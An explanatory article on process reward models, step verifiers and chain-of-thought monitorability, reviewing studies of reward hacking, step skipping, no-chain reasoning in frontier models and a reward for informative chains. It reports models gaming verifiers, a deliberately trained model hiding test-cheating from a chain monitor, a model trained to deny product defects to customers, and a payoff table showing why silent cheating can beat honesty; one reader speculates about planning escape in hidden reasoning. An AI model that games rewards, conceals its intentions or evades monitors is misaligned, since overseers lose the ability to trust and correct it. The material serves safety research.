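If the verifier estimates h at 0.02, 0.90 and 0.05 for the steps in the chain 48, 96, 144, the rewards, ln(1 − h), are −0.02, −2.30 and −0.05. Their sum is −2.37, the natural logarithm of S(3) = 0.093, so the step rewards are always consistent with the verdict on the whole solution.

No step can earn a positive reward, which removes the incentive to pad the chain with extra steps. This may create an incentive to skip steps instead, because a shorter chain has fewer steps that can lose reward. Whether jumping from 48 to 72 would increase the total reward depends on how much risk the verifier assigns to the jump, and verifiers are poor at detecting missing steps.

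The proposed verifier and the baselines were trained on the same Math-Shepherd data, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 when each verifier guided a search that started from 100 samples.

| Verifier | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, % | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, % | Llama-3.1-8B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 58.1 | 60.7 | 36.7 |
| Ordinary PRM | 58.0 | 60.1 | 39.5 |
| PRM trained to rank neighbouring steps | 58.8 | 61.1 | 41.3 |
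| PRM based on the log-ratio | 47.5 | 52.6 | 34.1 |
| Conditional reward model | 63.0 | 64.1 | 41.0 |

The log-ratio did worst with every reasoner. That supports the objection, but PRIME uses the ratio to train a reasoner and keeps updating the ratio, while this experiment used a fixed verifier for search.

In reinforcement learning experiments, rewards from other verifiers kept rising while accuracy fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. Conditional rewards avoided this and performed about as well as checking final answers. This is useful where no answer key exists, but the verifier itself was trained on problems with known answers. The method also treats every step in a training solution as sound if the final answer is right, so it still has the known problem of accepting wrong steps when their errors cancel out.

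### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

GRPO learns nothing from the rewards when all the solutions in a group get the same one, because every advantage is then zero. If each solution to a hard problem has a 2 percent chance of being right, a group of 16 will contain no correct solution 72 percent of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model produced groups with no correct solution for 45.6 percent of MATH training problems, and that one full pass of GRPO training reduced this only to 39.9 percent.

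VeriGate keeps the answer check in charge wherever it can distinguish between solutions. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training proceeds exactly as in GRPO, and the system consults the PRM only if every answer is wrong. It then gives step j of solution i the sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end,

c(i, j) = score(i, j) + score(i, j + 1) + … + score(i, last),

and converts this into an advantage by subtracting the average of c over all steps in the group and dividing by the standard deviation.

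The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics tests, calculated from the paper's results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The PRM was the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model, one of the best available.

| Reward during training | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Answer checks only, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Answer checks only, an improved GRPO | 26.6 |
| Product of PRM scores, for every problem | 10.0 |
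| Product of PRM scores, only if all answers are wrong | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step rewards, for every problem | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Replacing the answer check with the PRM more than halved accuracy, which strongly supports DeepSeek's decision. Using the same PRM only for groups with no right answer raised accuracy instead. Most of VeriGate's benefit therefore comes from restricting when the PRM is used, and a smaller part from rewarding individual steps. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoner, replacing the answer check lowered accuracy by only about one point.

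Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20 and 12 percent over GRPO for the two model sizes. These are averages of relative gains, in which solving one more of the 30 AIME problems counts as a 50 percent improvement. The average gains are 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, and about two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one competition test.

The VeriGate paper also checked for reward hacking by scoring solutions to hard problems with Math-Shepherd's PRM, which was not used in training. The reasoner trained on the product of PRM scores got 0.51 from the PRM it had trained on and only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's, while VeriGate's reasoner got 0.20 and 0.14. The first reasoner had clearly learned to get high scores from one particular PRM. But both reasoners solved fewer than 2 percent of these problems, and Math-Shepherd's PRM is weak at judging steps, so its higher score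 for VeriGate is only modest evidence of better reasoning.

The researchers prove that VeriGate is unaffected by any change that shifts or rescales all the summed scores for a problem equally, but padding a single solution can still be rewarded. Suppose two wrong solutions open with the same line, and the second adds two true but unnecessary remarks. The PRM scores the steps of the first 0.9, 0.3 and those of the second 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3. Summing the scores from the opening line onward gives 1.2 in the short solution and 3.0 in the long one. The average of these sums over all six steps is 1.35, so the same line receives a negative advantage in the short solution and a large positive one in the long solution. Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong limits how often this can happen, but it doesn't remove the incentive to pad.

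### Steps that a program can check

Reward hacking is harder if a program checks the steps by fixed rules. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in chess, where an engine can assess almost every claim about a position. They first fine-tuned reasoning models on 10,000 analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis covered three candidate moves and included claims such as what a move captures, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. During reinforcement learning, a program extracted these claims and checked them against the rules of chess and the engine's analysis.

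The total reward combined the quality of the chosen move, the format and a weighted average of the claim scores. During training, the weights shifted toward the kinds of claim the reasoner still got wrong.

| Reasoner and training | Best move found, % | Error in claimed chance of winning | Move agrees with own analysis, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.2 | 0.310 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, then move rewards only | 53.4 | 0.452 | 72.1 |
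| Qwen3-8B, then move and claim rewards | 53.6 | 0.218 | 97.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.5 | 0.346 | 97.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then move rewards only | 54.1 | 0.732 | 31.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then move and claim rewards | 54.5 | 0.286 | 98.5 |

Rewarding only the move made both models much better at chess but much worse at explaining their choices. In nearly 70 percent of positions, the Llama-based model chose a move other than the one its own analysis rated highest. Rewarding the claims in the analysis repaired it but hardly changed how often the models chose the best move. DeepMind had found much the same with grade-school problems in 2022, when process supervision improved the reasoning with little effect on the answers.

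Because training rewarded these claims, they were likely to improve somewhat. Kim and colleagues therefore also asked three language models to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. They compared a reasoner trained with the full method to one that found the best move equally often but was trained only on moves, without the initial fine-tuning. For Qwen, the ratings were 3.4 and 2.6, respectively. The fixed format may explain part of the difference, because two of the four criteria were clarity and fluency.

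A small Qwen model showed a similar pattern on GSM8K.

| Training | Right answers, % | Correct arithmetic in steps, % | Answer matches the chain, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44.6 | 63.8 | 82.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then answer rewards | 76.0 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then answer and step rewards | 76.3 | 90.5 | 88.9 |

The table shows that arithmetic improved slightly with answer rewards, although the abstract says it got worse. Agreement between the chain and the final answer fell. Using a program to reward this agreement can make the text consistent, but the model could still choose an answer first and write a chain to match.

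Rules can also check steps outside games and arithmetic. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) applied them to medical research, where reviewers judge whether flaws in a study could have biased its results. Published guidelines set the criteria and the rules for combining individual judgements into an overall rating, so a program can check whether a model followed them. Ought had proposed a similar kind of evidence review in 2022. Rewarding the checked steps gave F1 scores up to 6.5 percent higher than rewarding only the final rating, and the steps agreed better with the rating. Unlike in chess, the final results also improved, perhaps because the rating follows from the steps by rule.

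Both methods need a task whose steps fit a known pattern. FoVer (2025) uses formal tools less directly, to label training data for a PRM that can then judge ordinary text. According to *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026), FoVer uses the program Z3 to check steps in formal logic and the proof assistant Isabelle to check steps in mathematical proofs. The resulting PRM also became better at judging competition mathematics and reasoning in everyday language, which neither tool can check. The labels avoid both the cost of human annotators and the noise of sampled continuations. But outside formal problems, the PRM's scores are still estimates, so a reasoning model trained on them could exploit its mistakes.

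### Proofs without a final answer

An answer key can't be used to grade a proof, because the statement to be proved is already known. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, which had rejected learned rewards for reasoning in R1, returned to them for proof problems.

The developers trained a generative verifier on proofs that mathematical experts had graded. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with small errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap scores 0. The verifier lists the problems it finds and then gives a score, and training rewards it for matching the expert's grade.

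The verifier can earn this reward without identifying the real error. Suppose a proof by cases leaves out one case, so the expert gives it 0. The verifier could miss the omission, report a nonexistent algebraic error and still earn full reward for a score of 0. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier lists are real and justify the score. If they aren't, the verifier loses reward even when its score is right.

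The verifier's score then became the reward for a model that writes proofs. The model also had to assess its own proofs, and it received a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for wrongly calling a proof complete. This encouraged it to find and fix errors before submitting the proof.

The method falls between process and outcome supervision. The verifier checks the steps, so a proof can't score well just by arriving at the right statement. But the proof-writing model receives one score for the entire proof, so credit still has to be assigned to individual steps during training.

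## Reasoning that is no longer written down, 2025 to 2026

Models leave out steps partly because they imitate human text. Newer models can also work out more of an answer inside the network, so they need to write less and a step verifier has less to check.

A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so older models had to write out a reasoning chain to solve long problems, and the chain showed much of their work. Without a chain, Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 model solved about 5 percent of grade-school math problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97 percent of a similar set, GSM1K, without writing any steps, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought).

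### Measuring unwritten reasoning

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* evaluates models on more than 30,000 questions from 43 tests, answered without a reasoning chain. It estimates each model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. This was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and the figure for leading models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. According to MATS, a research training programme, the study also measures such tasks by the number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needs for them.

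The team's median forecast was that the horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They then ran GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the tests. They told it to give the answer as the first token of its reply and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens.

| Test, answered without written steps | GPT-5.5, % | GPT-6 Astra, % |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems, GSM1K | 84 | 97 |
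| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Graduate-level science, GPQA Diamond | 64 | 89 |
| Chains of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |

The look-up test is the most clearly relevant to process supervision. It contains chains of up to ten look-ups, each depending on the result of the one before, and Astra got them all right without writing any of them down. The comparison is slightly uneven because GPT-5.5 had eight attempts at each question, while Astra had one attempt and a different prompt. The researchers did not think this mattered much.

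Astra's time horizon is harder to estimate. It scored at least 98 percent on ten of the tests, which left too few long, hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. A curve fitted to the results from the short-answer tests put the horizon at 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit on the uncertainty. The researchers then added ten imaginary tests, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. That lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

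A reader objected to the assumed failures, and the estimate does depend on them. Other choices of imaginary tests gave median estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. On the 16 real tests that could still give a separate estimate, the typical horizon was only a few minutes, though this leaves out the tests Astra has nearly mastered. The raw scores are stronger evidence of improvement than any single horizon estimate.

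A horizon is also not a cutoff. In the adjusted fit, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, after a correction for lucky guesses, is about

1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.554).

This gives 80 percent for a task of a minute and a half, and 34 percent for a task of an hour.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, made its own estimate, which the Astra post gives as 30 minutes for mathematics alone. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

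Another Astra experiment shows that extra text can help a model even if the text contains no reasoning. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition problem, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers were irrelevant to the problems, so the model probably used the extra tokens to do more computation. Here the numbers were part of the question, but a model might use bland remarks in its own reasoning chain in the same way. A verifier would then read text that helped produce the answer but didn't describe how.

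### The link with pretraining and architecture

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects unwritten reasoning with how well a model predicts text. The researchers found that models reason better without a chain when their base model, the model as it stands after pretraining, has a lower perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)).

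If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing evenly among four options each time.

One likely reason for the link is that human text skips steps. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "In April she sold 48 clips and in May half as many, 72 in all". To give "72" a high probability, a model has to compute the missing 24 internally. Pretraining on such text therefore rewards a model for working out steps without writing them down.

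Developers are unlikely to stop improving their models' perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed it as a standard way to compare the intelligence of frontier models. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that perplexity is correlated with models' time horizons without a chain of thought, and asks all frontier developers to publish how the two relate in their models, as OpenAI has done. A correlation across models can't fully separate the effect of better prediction from the effects of other changes made at the same time.

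OpenAI found that some changes to a network's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. draganover points to looped transformers, which pass their internal results through the same layers several times before producing a token. Each loop allows more steps of computation that never appear as text. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this design.

### Ability, habit and the written chain

A model that can answer without writing out steps may still write them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which found that the model generally writes out its reasoning but can omit information when told to. The tests of Astra likewise measured what it could do when forbidden to write out steps, not what it does by default.

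Once a model no longer needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, a correct chain is weaker evidence of how it got there. Anwar and colleagues measured how much models' answers depend on their chains by cutting the chains off at successive points and checking whether each added stretch of reasoning changed the probability of the model's eventual answer. On GPQA Diamond, only 42 percent of the chains from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B contained a stretch that clearly changed this probability by at least ten percentage points. The test could miss many small effects, so the other 58 percent may still have influenced the answers.

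Most research on this problem concerns monitors, models that read another model's chain, its actions or both for signs of misbehaviour. Step verifiers look for mistakes instead, but monitors and verifiers both depend on the reasoner writing down the relevant reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that monitors catch more when they can read the chain than when they see only actions, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor.

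OpenAI reports in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, a released model, a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning chains compared with those of earlier models, according to the technology news site The Stack. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, responded that monitoring chains is a core part of OpenAI's safety strategy and "has no good substitute now".

Readers of the Astra estimate disagreed about how dangerous this is. One argued that in just four minutes of hidden thought, a model could consider escaping and choose harmless-looking first moves, and that it could do this many times during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if companies are competent and the measurements are done honestly.

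### Penalising what a chain says

If training penalises chains that reveal an intention to cheat, a model can avoid the penalty by changing only the words in its chain. Anwar and colleagues describe a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues, which found that training against a monitor can teach a model to keep the bad behaviour while making it less visible in the chain.

Suppose a reasoning model writes programs and earns 1 point for passing the visible tests. It can cheat by writing the expected answers into the program. A monitor reads the chain and deducts 0.8 points if it finds a stated plan to cheat. An honest attempt passes 40 percent of the time.

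| What the reasoner does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cheats and says so | 0.2 |
| Tries honestly | 0.4 |
| Cheats and says nothing | 1.0 |

Training will favour silent cheating unless the reasoner has to plan in writing to cheat reliably. If silent attempts succeed only 30 percent of the time, they earn an average reward of 0.3, and honesty earns more. If the reasoner improves until they succeed 60 percent of the time, silent cheating earns more than honesty. This kind of training therefore becomes riskier as the reasoner gets better at unwritten reasoning, because it loses less by keeping its plans out of the chain.

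Anwar and colleagues deliberately produced such a model by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. They picked a version that hid its cheating well. It cheated on 86.3 percent of the problems, and a monitor that read only the chain caught 1.4 percent of those cases. This shows that training pressure can produce concealment, but not how often it will, because they selected the model for hiding its cheating.

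Lighter pressure on reasoning chains may harm monitorability less. OpenAI accidentally graded reasoning chains during some of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in monitorability afterwards, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims to avoid grading chains.

Developers can also make chains less informative without grading their content. In work that Anwar and colleagues review, rewarding only the outputs led models to conceal their reasoning, and the models did the same on new tasks. Training a model on documents that described a monitor had a similar effect, and rewarding brevity removed reasoning that a monitor would have needed.

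### Do rewards for correct steps have the same effect?

These findings don't transfer directly to step rewards in mathematics, because the two kinds of reward judge different things. A statement such as "I'll copy the expected answers" is evidence of a fault in the program, and deleting it hides the fault without fixing it. In mathematics, a step such as "48 + 24 = 62" is itself the fault, so correcting the sum to 72 improves the chain, and also the answer if the answer depends on the chain. Mathematical answers can also be checked independently, whereas a developer who penalises stated intentions may have no other way to detect the behaviour.

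The difference shrinks when a model can find the answer without its chain. A step reward then trains the model to write a derivation that a verifier will accept, which may not be the reasoning it used. Kim and colleagues' chess models became much better at explaining their moves but no better at choosing them. This fits that possibility but doesn't establish it, because the explanations also came to agree with the moves.

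Step rewards can already encourage a reasoning model to skip doubtful steps, because verifiers often miss omissions. The incentive is stronger when the model can do those steps without writing them down and still reach the answer. The written chain would then show fewer errors but also less of the reasoning.

The concern therefore applies most to open-ended work, where there is no answer check, the verifier is poor at detecting gaps and the reasoner can do much of the task internally. It applies least where a program can check both the steps and the result. Baker and colleagues' finding was about monitors of misbehaviour, so it is still unclear how strongly rewards for correct steps would cause concealment.

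### Leaving chains unrewarded

One response is to treat the chain as evidence and keep it out of the reward. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who come from universities, safety institutes and several rival laboratories, call readable chains a "unique opportunity" for safety because developers can search them for an intention to misbehave. They acknowledge that monitors miss some misbehaviour and warn that the opportunity may be fragile. They ask frontier developers to consider how their training decisions affect monitorability.

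That fragility is an argument for leaving chains unrewarded, since training is less likely to teach a model to disguise its chain if nothing written there affects its reward. Anwar and colleagues note that leading developers avoid putting direct pressure on the style or content of chains.

This policy conflicts with process supervision in reinforcement learning, which rewards the content of the chain by design. A developer can still follow the policy and use a step verifier only to choose among finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did. This preserves the chain as evidence but gives up any gains from training on step rewards.

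However, developers can't preserve the chain indefinitely just by not grading it. Better pretraining reduces a model's need to write out its reasoning, and rewards for the answer also shape the text that leads to it. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can make a model better at controlling what its chain shows.

### Rewarding chains for being informative

Anwar and colleagues propose a different kind of reward. They train a model to write chains that are informative about its own output, without telling it what the chain should say or whether the output is good. In their notation X is the prompt, Z the chain and O the output. The quantity they increase is the conditional mutual information

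I(O; Z | X),

which measures how much reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already read the prompt.

To estimate it, the model writes n chains and outputs for the same prompt. The reward for pair i is

rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where the sum runs over all n chains. The first term is the probability of the output after its own chain, and the second is its average probability after all the chains in the group. Quiet-STaR used nearly the same comparison to reward its hidden thoughts, but those had to predict the next words of a document, while these chains have to predict what the model itself goes on to write.

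Suppose a reasoning model writes four chains for a programming problem. Its program either cheats by listing the expected answers or uses a real method. The probabilities are invented, and each program is treated as a single token.

| Chain | Program it led to | Probability after this chain | Average over all four | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll return the answers the tests expect." | cheats | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
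| "Let me write the function." | cheats | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| "I'll sort the list, then count repeats." | real method | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| "First sort, then compare neighbours." | real method | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The vague chain gets the lowest reward because it gives no clue that the program will cheat. The chain that discloses the cheating gets the highest, so the objective encourages disclosure without discouraging cheating. The objective also doesn't measure correctness. A chain that contains "48 + 24 = 62" and leads to an answer of 62 could earn a high reward, because the error explains the answer.

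The full method also caps the highest rewards within each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative chains, and limits how far the model can change the outputs that follow from a given chain. Without that limit, the model could develop a private code in which "Let me write the function" meant cheating and "Let me write a function" meant an honest attempt. The chain would then be perfectly informative in the mathematical sense but useless to a reader. The limit discourages such codes but can't guarantee that none will develop.

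The method uses no labels or monitor, so training doesn't show the model a particular monitor to evade. The price is that it can't target the information that matters most. If Y is a property of the output, such as whether the program cheats, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

The first term on the right is what the chain reveals about cheating, and the second is everything else it reveals about the output. The total can rise while the first term falls, for example if chains include more detail about the program's layout but less about its purpose. An earlier paper by members of the same team, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), shows that this can't happen if training only adds relevant information to the chain and never removes any. According to the paper, real training may not meet this condition, but monitoring in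 its experiments was generally more accurate when mutual information was higher.

### What the information reward changed

The most direct test on the Qwen model that hid its cheating asked whether the new training could undo the concealment.

| Training | Cheats, % | Really solves the problem, % | Cheating that the monitor catches, % | False alarms, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, the concealing model | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
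| Reward for longer chains | 64.4 | 26.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Information reward without the limit on outputs | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Full method | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

With the full method, cheating that the monitor missed fell from about 85 to 17 percent of all programs, mostly because the model cheated less, although the training didn't reward real solutions. The researchers found that the model had shifted towards chains that already led it to correct programs. Longer chains don't explain the result, because the model rewarded for length wrote chains of almost the same average length and still concealed nearly all its cheating. Even after the full training, the monitor missed more than three-fifths of the remaining cheating.

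A second experiment used gpt-oss-120B. The researchers had first trained it to hide product defects from customers, then trained it on documents describing a monitor. The new training reduced false denials from 55.6 to 24.5 percent of cases with a defect, and the monitor caught 93.1 percent of the remaining deceptive answers, up from 39.5 percent. The repair was only partial, since the original gpt-oss-120B had denied defects less than 1 percent of the time.

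The experiment closest to the problem of omitted steps began by rewarding gpt-oss-120B for short chains. A language model then rated each chain from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The combined score on GPQA Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Training with the information reward recovered 56 percent of that loss and kept 80 percent of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics from AIME, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss. Rewarding length alone did about as well in this experiment, so the information reward's main advantage appeared in cases where a model was hiding something.

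The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. On three safety tests, a monitor became better at predicting from part of a chain whether the answer would be harmful. On HarmBench, for example, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and harmful answers) rose from 63.8 to 74.6 percent, even though the chains became shorter. The method had less effect on whether chains influenced answers. For gpt-oss-120B with shortened chains, the share of chains with a stretch that clearly changed the answer rose from 37.4 to at most 41.9 percent, which is within the margin of error.

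A model can raise its information reward by copying its answer into the chain, but a verifier would learn nothing about the steps from the copy. Anwar and colleagues removed the copied answers they could detect and found that monitorability hardly changed. In the programming experiment, the chains also became more accurate about the programs. The concealing model had often described a general method in its chain and then written the expected answers into the program.

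The tests used open models with up to about 120 billion parameters, and mostly short tasks. Applying the method to agents that act over many steps would take a lot of compute, because the system has to score alternative continuations. The researchers also don't know whether the gains would survive further training, attempts at evasion, or models getting better at reasoning without a written chain.
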